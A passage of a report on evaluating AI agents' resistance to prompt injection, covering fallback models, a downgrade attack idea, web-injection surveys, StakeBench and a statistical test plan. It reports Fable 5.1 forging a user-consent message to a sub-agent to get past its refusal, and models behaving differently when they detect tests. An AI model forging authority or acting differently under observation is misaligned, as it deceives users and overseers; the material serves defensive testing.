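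| Browsing | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

In the first coding test, Fable 5.1's score almost entirely reflected the performance of Opus 4.8. An earlier result supports this reading. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 itself without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Those rates are close to the 9.70% and 2.42% for Fable 5, for which Opus 4.8 answered 99% of requests.

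paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, goes too far in claiming that every successful attack ran on the fallback model. That was true in both coding tests, but 13 attacks in the other tests succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself.

The zeros in the coding rows are also weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the cybersecurity classifier let through, so the payloads most like hacking probably went to Opus 4.8. The attacks may also have suited the older model better, since Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier Claude models and the testers had developed their browser attacks on Opus 4.7. Anthropic could measure how much more resistant Fable 5.1 is by running the same attacks on it with the fallback off.

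For customers, the behavior of the whole product matters most, and that includes the fallback. The fallback may also give attackers an opening. If text in a payload can trigger the cybersecurity classifier, an attacker could include such text so that a weaker model processes the rest, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. Anthropic doesn't report whether the payload or the user's task triggered the classifier, but a tester could find out by running the same tasks without a payload and comparing how often the fallback occurs. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers interact badly and is working on the problem.

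Falling back also reduces utility. As paddo notes, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because of the cybersecurity safeguards, even though the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

Outside testers can miss the fallback to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluations of Fable 5 in which flagged prompts went to Opus 4.8, and Claude Code recorded this in a separate log event. A tester who didn't check for those events could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Test logs should therefore name the model that produced each response, and a release report should give the attack success rate for each model as well as for the product. Organisations with access to Mythos also need separate results, because their requests will probably trigger fewer fallbacks.

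### False claims of authority inside the product

Anthropic's injection tests cover content that an agent reads while working, but it describes no test in which one agent passes an injected instruction to another. Its monitoring of internal use shows why such a test would be worthwhile. In one case, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. A sub-agent refused because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent with a message written as if it came from the user, which falsely stated that the user had written the review. Auto mode blocked the command.

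No attacker was involved, and Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Still, the message contained the same kind of false claim of authority that attackers put in payloads. A separate audit found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify more readily than Opus 5 did. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of multi-agent systems and very long tasks. A delegation simulation could plant a payload that gives an agent a reason to invent the user's approval, then check whether a sub-agent acts on that invented approval.

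### What other developers publish

Reflection AI, the start-up behind the open model Beam, publishes a similar range of tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers the company's own injection tests and three exercises run by Gray Swan: automated attacks with Shade, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and a public contest with prizes. Anyone can download Beam and run it without Reflection's safeguards, so results for the unprotected model matter more to Beam's users than to Cowork's customers.

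OpenAI and Google have disclosed their work in different forms. Early in 2026, a VentureBeat comparison credited only one developer with publishing numbers for prompt injection. It also cited tests of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a maker of AI security testing tools, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's card had no equivalent figures. OpenAI has described the automated attacker it built for its Atlas browser and how it designs agents to limit the damage from an attack, but buyers can't tell from a description of methods how often attacks succeed.

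Google DeepMind's study of agent swarms tested attacks on Gemini without Google's surrounding protections, so its rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's rates for browsing in auto mode. Anthropic's card includes a score for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but a buyer who used it would be relying on a figure published by Google's competitor.

To make their cards comparable, developers would need to use the same benchmark version and number of tries, and state which safeguards were on. Gray Swan's tests are the closest to a common standard, since both Anthropic and Reflection use them, but a mistake by Gray Swan can affect several developers' results.

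### Developers as their own examiners

Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected this in the Fable 5.1 card. *Gray Swan*, an online profile of the firm, reports that the two companies had also found and corrected grading errors in the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. They deserve credit for publishing the corrections, but few outsiders could have found the errors.

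In the September results, Anthropic gives Fable 5 a success rate of 0.6% after one try. But when it separates the runs by which model answered, the rates are 1.13% for the older models and 1.43% for Fable 5 itself. An ordinary average of those two rates would be at least 1.13%, so Anthropic must have calculated the 0.6% differently, perhaps by giving each scenario equal weight. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy in the card, though it is as large as some of the gaps between models.

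A developer testing its own model can switch off individual safeguards, inspect the model's reasoning and test before anyone is at risk. Outside testing has been harder, since Fable 5 refused some evaluators' test prompts and other evaluators withheld theirs because Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days. But the developer also chooses the scenarios, decides which results to publish and has a commercial interest in low attack success rates. Anthropic published a 56.87% success rate against its new model, which is evidence that it doesn't publish only flattering results, but readers can't tell from this what it left out. Results would be stronger evidence if an independent tester chose some of the attacks and could publish without the developer's approval.

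Even with an independent tester, some doubt would remain, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

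The audit looked for misaligned behaviour in general, so the 43% doesn't apply directly to injection tests. But if a model is more likely to resist a planted email when it detects signs of a test, its release scores will overstate its resistance to real attacks. A developer could check for this by putting the same payload in an obviously artificial inbox and in one copied, with permission, from real use. A higher attack success rate in the realistic inbox would be a reason to distrust the published score.

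## What a test suite should cover before an agent is deployed

No single test described so far is enough to determine whether an agent is ready for release. Each one held some conditions constant to measure others, and an agent may be weakest under a condition that none of them varied.

| Test | What the testers varied | Who attacked | What counted as success | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
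| Aydin's trials | Type of reasoning failure; guardrail on or off | Preset prompts | A measured failure, such as repeating a false claim | Agents with tools |
| AgentDojo | User's task and attacker's goal | A standard payload | A program finds that the attacker's goal was achieved | Attacks written for the agent being tested |
| Sakib and colleagues' placement test | Entry point | One fixed payload | Same as AgentDojo | Attackers who revise the payload |
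| 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge | Operator's policy and model | Almost 2,000 people | The agent breaks the policy | Hand-offs between agents |
| *MasDrift* | Structure of the team | Nobody | An agent takes an action the user had reserved | Injected instructions |
| *MemoryDojo* | Memory system | A planted payload, later refined | The attacker's goal is achieved in a later session | Entry points other than tool output |
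| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Scenario and model | 464 people who could read the conversation | Usually a harmful action plus a reply that hides it | Attacks that the agent revealed |
| Nasr and colleagues' study | Defence | Search programs, trained attacker models and people | The defence fails to stop the attack | Defences that fix the agent's plan in advance |
| Costa and colleagues' test of FIDES | Policy checks on or off | AgentDojo's attacks | An injection succeeds despite the checks | Attacks that change only the agent's answer |
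| Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 | Safeguards; number of tries | Gray Swan's attacks and professional testers | The injection works | Instructions passed between agents |

### From the gaps to a suite

A tester can fill these gaps by starting from an inventory of the product. It lists everything that enters the model's context, who can write in each place, and every action the agent can take. The suite then has seven parts:

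1. **Legitimate tasks.** These should include honest requests that resemble attacks, such as a manager's email asking the assistant to forward a file. Otherwise an agent that ignores every instruction in an email would get a good score.
2. **Every entry point.** The tester puts the same payload in each place where an outsider can write, including tool descriptions and images.
3. **Operator policies.** Each rule needs an attack that tries to break it and an honest request just inside the limit.
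4. **Hand-offs and memory.** The tester follows a payload from one agent to the next and from one session to a later one.
5. **Repeated and adaptive attacks.** The report states how many tries the attacker had and what the attacker knew.
6. **Concealment.** The tester records the harmful action and the agent's final reply as separate results, because a hidden theft and a confessed one are both thefts.
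7. **Utility with safeguards on.** The legitimate tasks run again with the filters, permissions and approval requests that customers will have.

Testing every combination thoroughly would take far too many runs. A sensible order is to run fixed attacks, which are quick, on every combination, then use adaptive attackers on the combinations where those attacks succeeded or where a successful attack could do the most damage. The developer shouldn't skip a combination just because the fixed attacks failed there, since adaptive attackers have often succeeded where fixed ones never worked.

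### What official and professional bodies ask for

Official and professional bodies recommend some of these parts, but the documents discussed here don't legally require anyone to run a test. A customer could still make the recommendations binding by writing them into a contract.

OWASP, the software security foundation, published a new Top 10 for language model applications on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency came next, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti (2026), which sells security testing, says the ranking still rests mainly on a vote, and that the vote didn't always match the incident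 data OWASP analysed for the first time this year. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what practitioners fear than of how often attacks happen. The prompt injection entry now also covers attacks that persist in memory or arrive in another medium, such as an image, which supports including both in a test suite.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is more useful than the Top 10 for test procedures. It has separate tests for prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and says it covers an AI system's application, model, data and infrastructure.

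The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more about evaluation in general than about injection tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. It covers only automated benchmarks, so a developer who hires human attackers needs other guidance. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a general framework for testing AI systems, including agents. On 9 November, NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on the catalogue until 18 December and intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

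The most specific advice comes from NIST's AI centre, CAISI (recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), which ran the hijacking tests on AgentDojo. It concluded from those tests that testers should keep improving shared benchmarks, write attacks for the system being tested, report each harmful task separately, and try each attack more than once. In January 2026 it also asked the public for examples and recommendations on agent security, which may inform future guidelines (Federal Register, 2026).

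David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre links his advice to a European standard on baseline security for AI, but he focuses on design and monitoring and doesn't set out a test. He usefully warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends testing with known injection patterns, including indirect ones. These tests are a reasonable minimum, but used alone they would make many agents look safer than they are.

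A developer can follow all of the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, without testing for prompt injection, because the document excludes adversarial testing and agent tests. It refers readers elsewhere for agent tests.

### Injections already on the web

Developers can't determine from any of this guidance which attacks a particular agent will meet. For agents that browse, the best evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding data from two internet scanning services brought the total to 15,387.

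| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

(Some injections have more than one aim.)

In the web crawl, site operators had written about 81% of the injections, and visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. Most of the people who wrote the injections were not criminals, and many were trying to keep AI away from their content. A success check should therefore test whether the agent did harm, since an agent that obeys a notice not to reuse someone's biography has arguably behaved well.

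The researchers chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 1.1% when they received its HTML code or a structured snapshot. Most injections are in parts of a page that people can't see, and converting the page to plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. The rate was 0.2% for the raw server response, but 26% of those runs ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the agent's answer doesn't prove that it resisted.

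By these figures, an agent that reads 10,000 random pages a day as plain text would meet an injection roughly every 12 days and follow one roughly every ten months. The real rates could be much higher or lower, because agents don't visit random pages, the search found only known phrases, and the models were writing summaries and had no tools to misuse.

The developer can use the survey to choose the nuisances that ordinary tasks should contain, such as bot checks and commands to write nonsense. The developer should choose harmful goals for the test attacks mainly by how much damage they would do, even if the survey rarely found them. Data theft, for example, is rare on public web pages, but an attacker who wants one company's files would probably email that company, and a web crawl would not find the email.

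### Who is harmed

The victim of an injection may be someone other than the agent's user. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang and colleagues who built AgentPI) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark set in a working copy of an online shop. Its indirect attacks use only product reviews, ratings and sellers' descriptions, which an ordinary participant could write. The attacks can harm the user, sellers or the platform. For example, an agent might leak the user's address or cancel an order because of instructions in a fake review.

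StakeBench records whether the attack succeeded and, separately, whether it disrupted the user's task. Together these give four outcomes.

| | User's task intact | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | The agent resists | The agent is derailed, though the attacker gains nothing |
| **Attack succeeds** | The user may notice nothing | Both the user and the target lose |

Attacks on users succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the task in only 19%. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, depending on the agent, and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. A developer who checked only whether the agent completed the shopping task would miss many successful attacks on both groups. Tests of an email assistant should also consider the user's colleagues, who may act on a false message sent from the user's account.

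Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on users and sellers nearly always harm the platform too. But they had labeled every such indirect attack in advance as harming the platform, so this conclusion follows from their labels and provides little evidence about how agents behave.

Two smaller experiments are more useful for designing scenarios. In one, attempts to make the agent buy a particular product succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when the product was in the category the user had asked for, but in only 28% to 31% when it was not. In the other, attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time when the agent started at the payload, but 70.8% when it started at the shop's home page, because it often failed before reaching the attack. A tester should use both starting points, because a more capable agent would reach the payload more often.

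### Testing the product that customers get

StakeBench also shows why a score for the model alone can mislead. It tested two browser agents with the same two models. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 26.9 percentage points in NanoBrowser, from 41.7% to 68.6%, but by only 0.9 points in BrowserUse. A developer who had compared the models in only one agent could not have predicted the result in the other.

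The release test should run on the exact configuration that customers will use. The tester records the model's version and any fallback model, the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions, the filters, the memory settings, and how the product converts web pages into text. Page conversion is easy to forget, but in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, models followed injections more than three times as often in plain text as in HTML. Tests with individual safeguards switched off are worth running for diagnosis, but the release decision should rest on tests of the complete product.

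### An email assistant in 1,200 runs

If an assistant reads a user's mail, drafts replies and manages the calendar without working with other agents, its test suite doesn't need to cover hand-offs between agents.

| Entry points | Harmful actions | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an email | Forward a confidential file to an outsider | A stranger with a standard payload |
| Attachment | Set up a rule that forwards all future mail | A con artist posing as a supplier |
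| Calendar invitation | Permanently delete messages | A copier who reuses attacks that beat other models |
| Web page linked from an email | Send a false payment request in the user's name | A specialist who knows the safeguards and practises on another copy |
| Note in the assistant's memory | Leave an urgent email out of a summary | |
| | Accept a fake meeting | |

With ten runs of each combination, the total is:

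5 entry points × 6 actions × 4 attackers × 10 runs = 1,200 runs

In each run, the user gives the assistant an ordinary task that leads it to the payload. When the payload is a note in memory, the tester plants it in one session and gives the task in a later one. The specialist starts each search from scratch and has a fixed number of practice attempts, which don't count as runs, before delivering one payload to the assistant that the tester is scoring.

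The tester records whether the assistant read the payload, whether it attempted the harmful action, whether the action succeeded, whether the final reply revealed it, and whether the assistant completed the user's task. A run in which the assistant never read the payload still counts in the overall rate, but is not evidence that the model resisted.

Running fifty legitimate tasks four times each adds 200 clean runs with the safeguards on. Another 200 with the safeguards off show how much they reduce task completion. If the assistant completes the task in about 90% of the 200 runs, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points.

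### What no successes would prove

Imagine that none of the 1,200 attacks succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every run had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of seeing no successes in n runs would be (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3 ÷ n. The limit depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the results.

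| Results for | Runs | Upper limit if no attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| One attacker | 300 | 1.0% |
| One entry point | 240 | 1.2% |
| One harmful action | 200 | 1.5% |
| One combination | 10 | 26% |

The 0.25% limit applies to the average over all 120 combinations, even if some are more vulnerable than others. But an attacker doesn't choose combinations at random. Suppose the specialist can use a calendar invitation to delete messages 10% of the time and every other attack always fails. The average success rate is only 0.08%, and there is a 35% chance that the calendar attack would fail in all ten runs, leaving the weakness undiscovered.

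Bringing the limit below 5% for every combination takes 59 runs each without a success, or 7,080 in total, and bringing it below 1% takes 299 each, or 35,880. A plan that needs fewer runs is to start with the 1,200 and then add more where the harm would be severe. Forwarding a file, setting up a forwarding rule and deleting messages account for 60 combinations, which would need 3,540 runs at 59 each.

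All of these limits assume independent runs, but ten runs of the same payload in the same inbox are likely to have similar results. If the ten runs of each combination always ended the same way, the test would contain only 120 independent observations, and the limit for the average would rise from 0.25% to about 2.5%. Even the 2.5% limit assumes that the combinations are unrelated, and one weakness could affect many of them. The tester can reduce the problem by writing ten different payloads for each combination, varying the inbox, and resetting the assistant's memory between runs.

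NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may not accurately quantify uncertainty. For ordinary accuracy tests, NIST used a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and separates that from other sources of variation. The same approach could separate a hard scenario from a weak agent, though it could estimate little from a test with no successes.

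If one attack succeeds, the upper limit for the whole test rises only to about 0.4%. The successful attack is more informative than the new average, so the tester should repeat it, try it with the other entry points and harmful actions, and find out why it worked.

### Checking the judge

The count of successful attacks is only as accurate as the check used to identify them. A program can reliably determine whether a file left the company, but a language model or a person has to judge whether a summary omitted something important.

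StakeBench used GPT-5 as the judge for all its labels. On a random half of the runs, GPT-5's labels for whether an attack had succeeded matched human labels 90.7% of the time. Agreement is a weak measure when successes are rare. If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every attack a failure will match human labels 98% of the time. GPT-5 also judged runs by agents that ran on GPT-5, so any blind spot shared by judge and agent could have affected the results.

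Two error rates are more useful: the share of successful attacks that the judge misses and the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. The tester can estimate the first by giving the judge records of attacks known to have succeeded, including subtle ones. If it catches all of 60 such attacks, its miss rate is probably below 5%, at least for attacks like those. People should also review every run the judge marks as a success and a random sample of the rest, without seeing its verdicts.

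With both error rates, the tester can correct the measured attack success rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge marks 12 of the 1,200 runs as successes, or 1%. If it never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of real successes, as the judge in the *INFUSE* study did in its checked sample, the true rate is 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7% (20 runs). For a test with no recorded successes, the same miss rate would raise the upper limit on the success rate from 0.25% to 0.42%.

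### Release limits by severity

The developer should set a separate limit for attacks at each level of severity, because under a single limit a fake meeting would count as much as a stolen file. The developer should set these limits before the test, when nobody knows which ones the agent will fail to meet. The figures below are illustrative.

| Severity | Actions | Upper limit allowed | Runs needed with no success | Runs in the example | Limit the example can show |
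|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, hard to undo | Forward a file, set up a forwarding rule, delete messages | 0.1% | 2,995 | 600 | 0.5% |
| Serious | False payment request, hidden urgent email | 1% | 299 | 400 | 0.75% |
| Minor | Fake meeting | 5% | 59 | 200 | 1.5% |

Even with no successful attacks, the assistant would fail the severe category, because 600 runs are too few to bring the upper end of the uncertainty range within the limit. The limits apply to that upper end rather than the measured rate because otherwise a developer could pass more easily by testing less.

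The acceptable success rate for attacks also depends on how many there are. If 100,000 users each face one competent attempt to steal a file each year, a success rate of 0.1% means 100 thefts a year. A company that can't accept that should restrict the action, for example by letting the assistant attach files only to messages for approved recipients, and then test the restriction directly. If even one attack with severe consequences succeeds in testing, the developer should hold the release until it has fixed the cause and repeated the test.

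The test suite should set a separate minimum for utility, because an assistant that refuses most of its work could otherwise pass. The company might require the assistant to complete at least 85% of the legitimate tasks with every safeguard on.

### Keeping some attacks secret

Developers who can see every test attack may defend against only those attacks. The tester should divide the attacks into a development set and a secret set for the release decision. A random split could put versions of the same trick in both sets, so it is better to reserve whole techniques for the secret set and, if possible, all the attacks by one of the writers.

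The secret set of attacks becomes less useful each time someone tests against it. If a team fails, changes the filter and tries again ten times, it gradually fits the filter to the secret attacks, even if it sees only the scores. After a release decision, the tester should move the used attacks to the development set and write new ones.

CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo for other researchers to use. A company can similarly publish its scenarios, success checks and attack budget without revealing its secret attacks, so that outsiders can criticise the method.

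### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration tested. Rerunning the whole suite after every correction to the system prompt would be wasteful, but some changes that look small create new ways to attack the agent.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, including a fallback or an automatic update | The whole suite |
| System prompt | Policy tests, legitimate tasks and a sample of attacks at every entry point |
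| New tool or changed description | Attacks through that tool, and attacks elsewhere that could make the agent use it |
| Wider permission | Every harmful action that the permission allows, from every entry point |
| Narrower permission | Legitimate tasks, and a check that the restriction works |
| Filter, memory or page conversion | Attacks that pass through that part, and legitimate tasks |

New tools need particular care because they can make an existing weakness dangerous. An assistant that treats false claims in a calendar invitation as true may do little harm while it can only summarise the day. If it is then given a tool for sending files, the same mistake could leak them.

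A short set of attacks can run automatically after every change, but it can only catch large problems. If all 100 attacks in a set fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. If any attack succeeds, the longer tests should be run.

The product also needs retesting even when it hasn't changed, because attackers find new methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The company can use logs to find attacks to add to the suite. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. For an email assistant, those logs would contain private messages, so the company would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.
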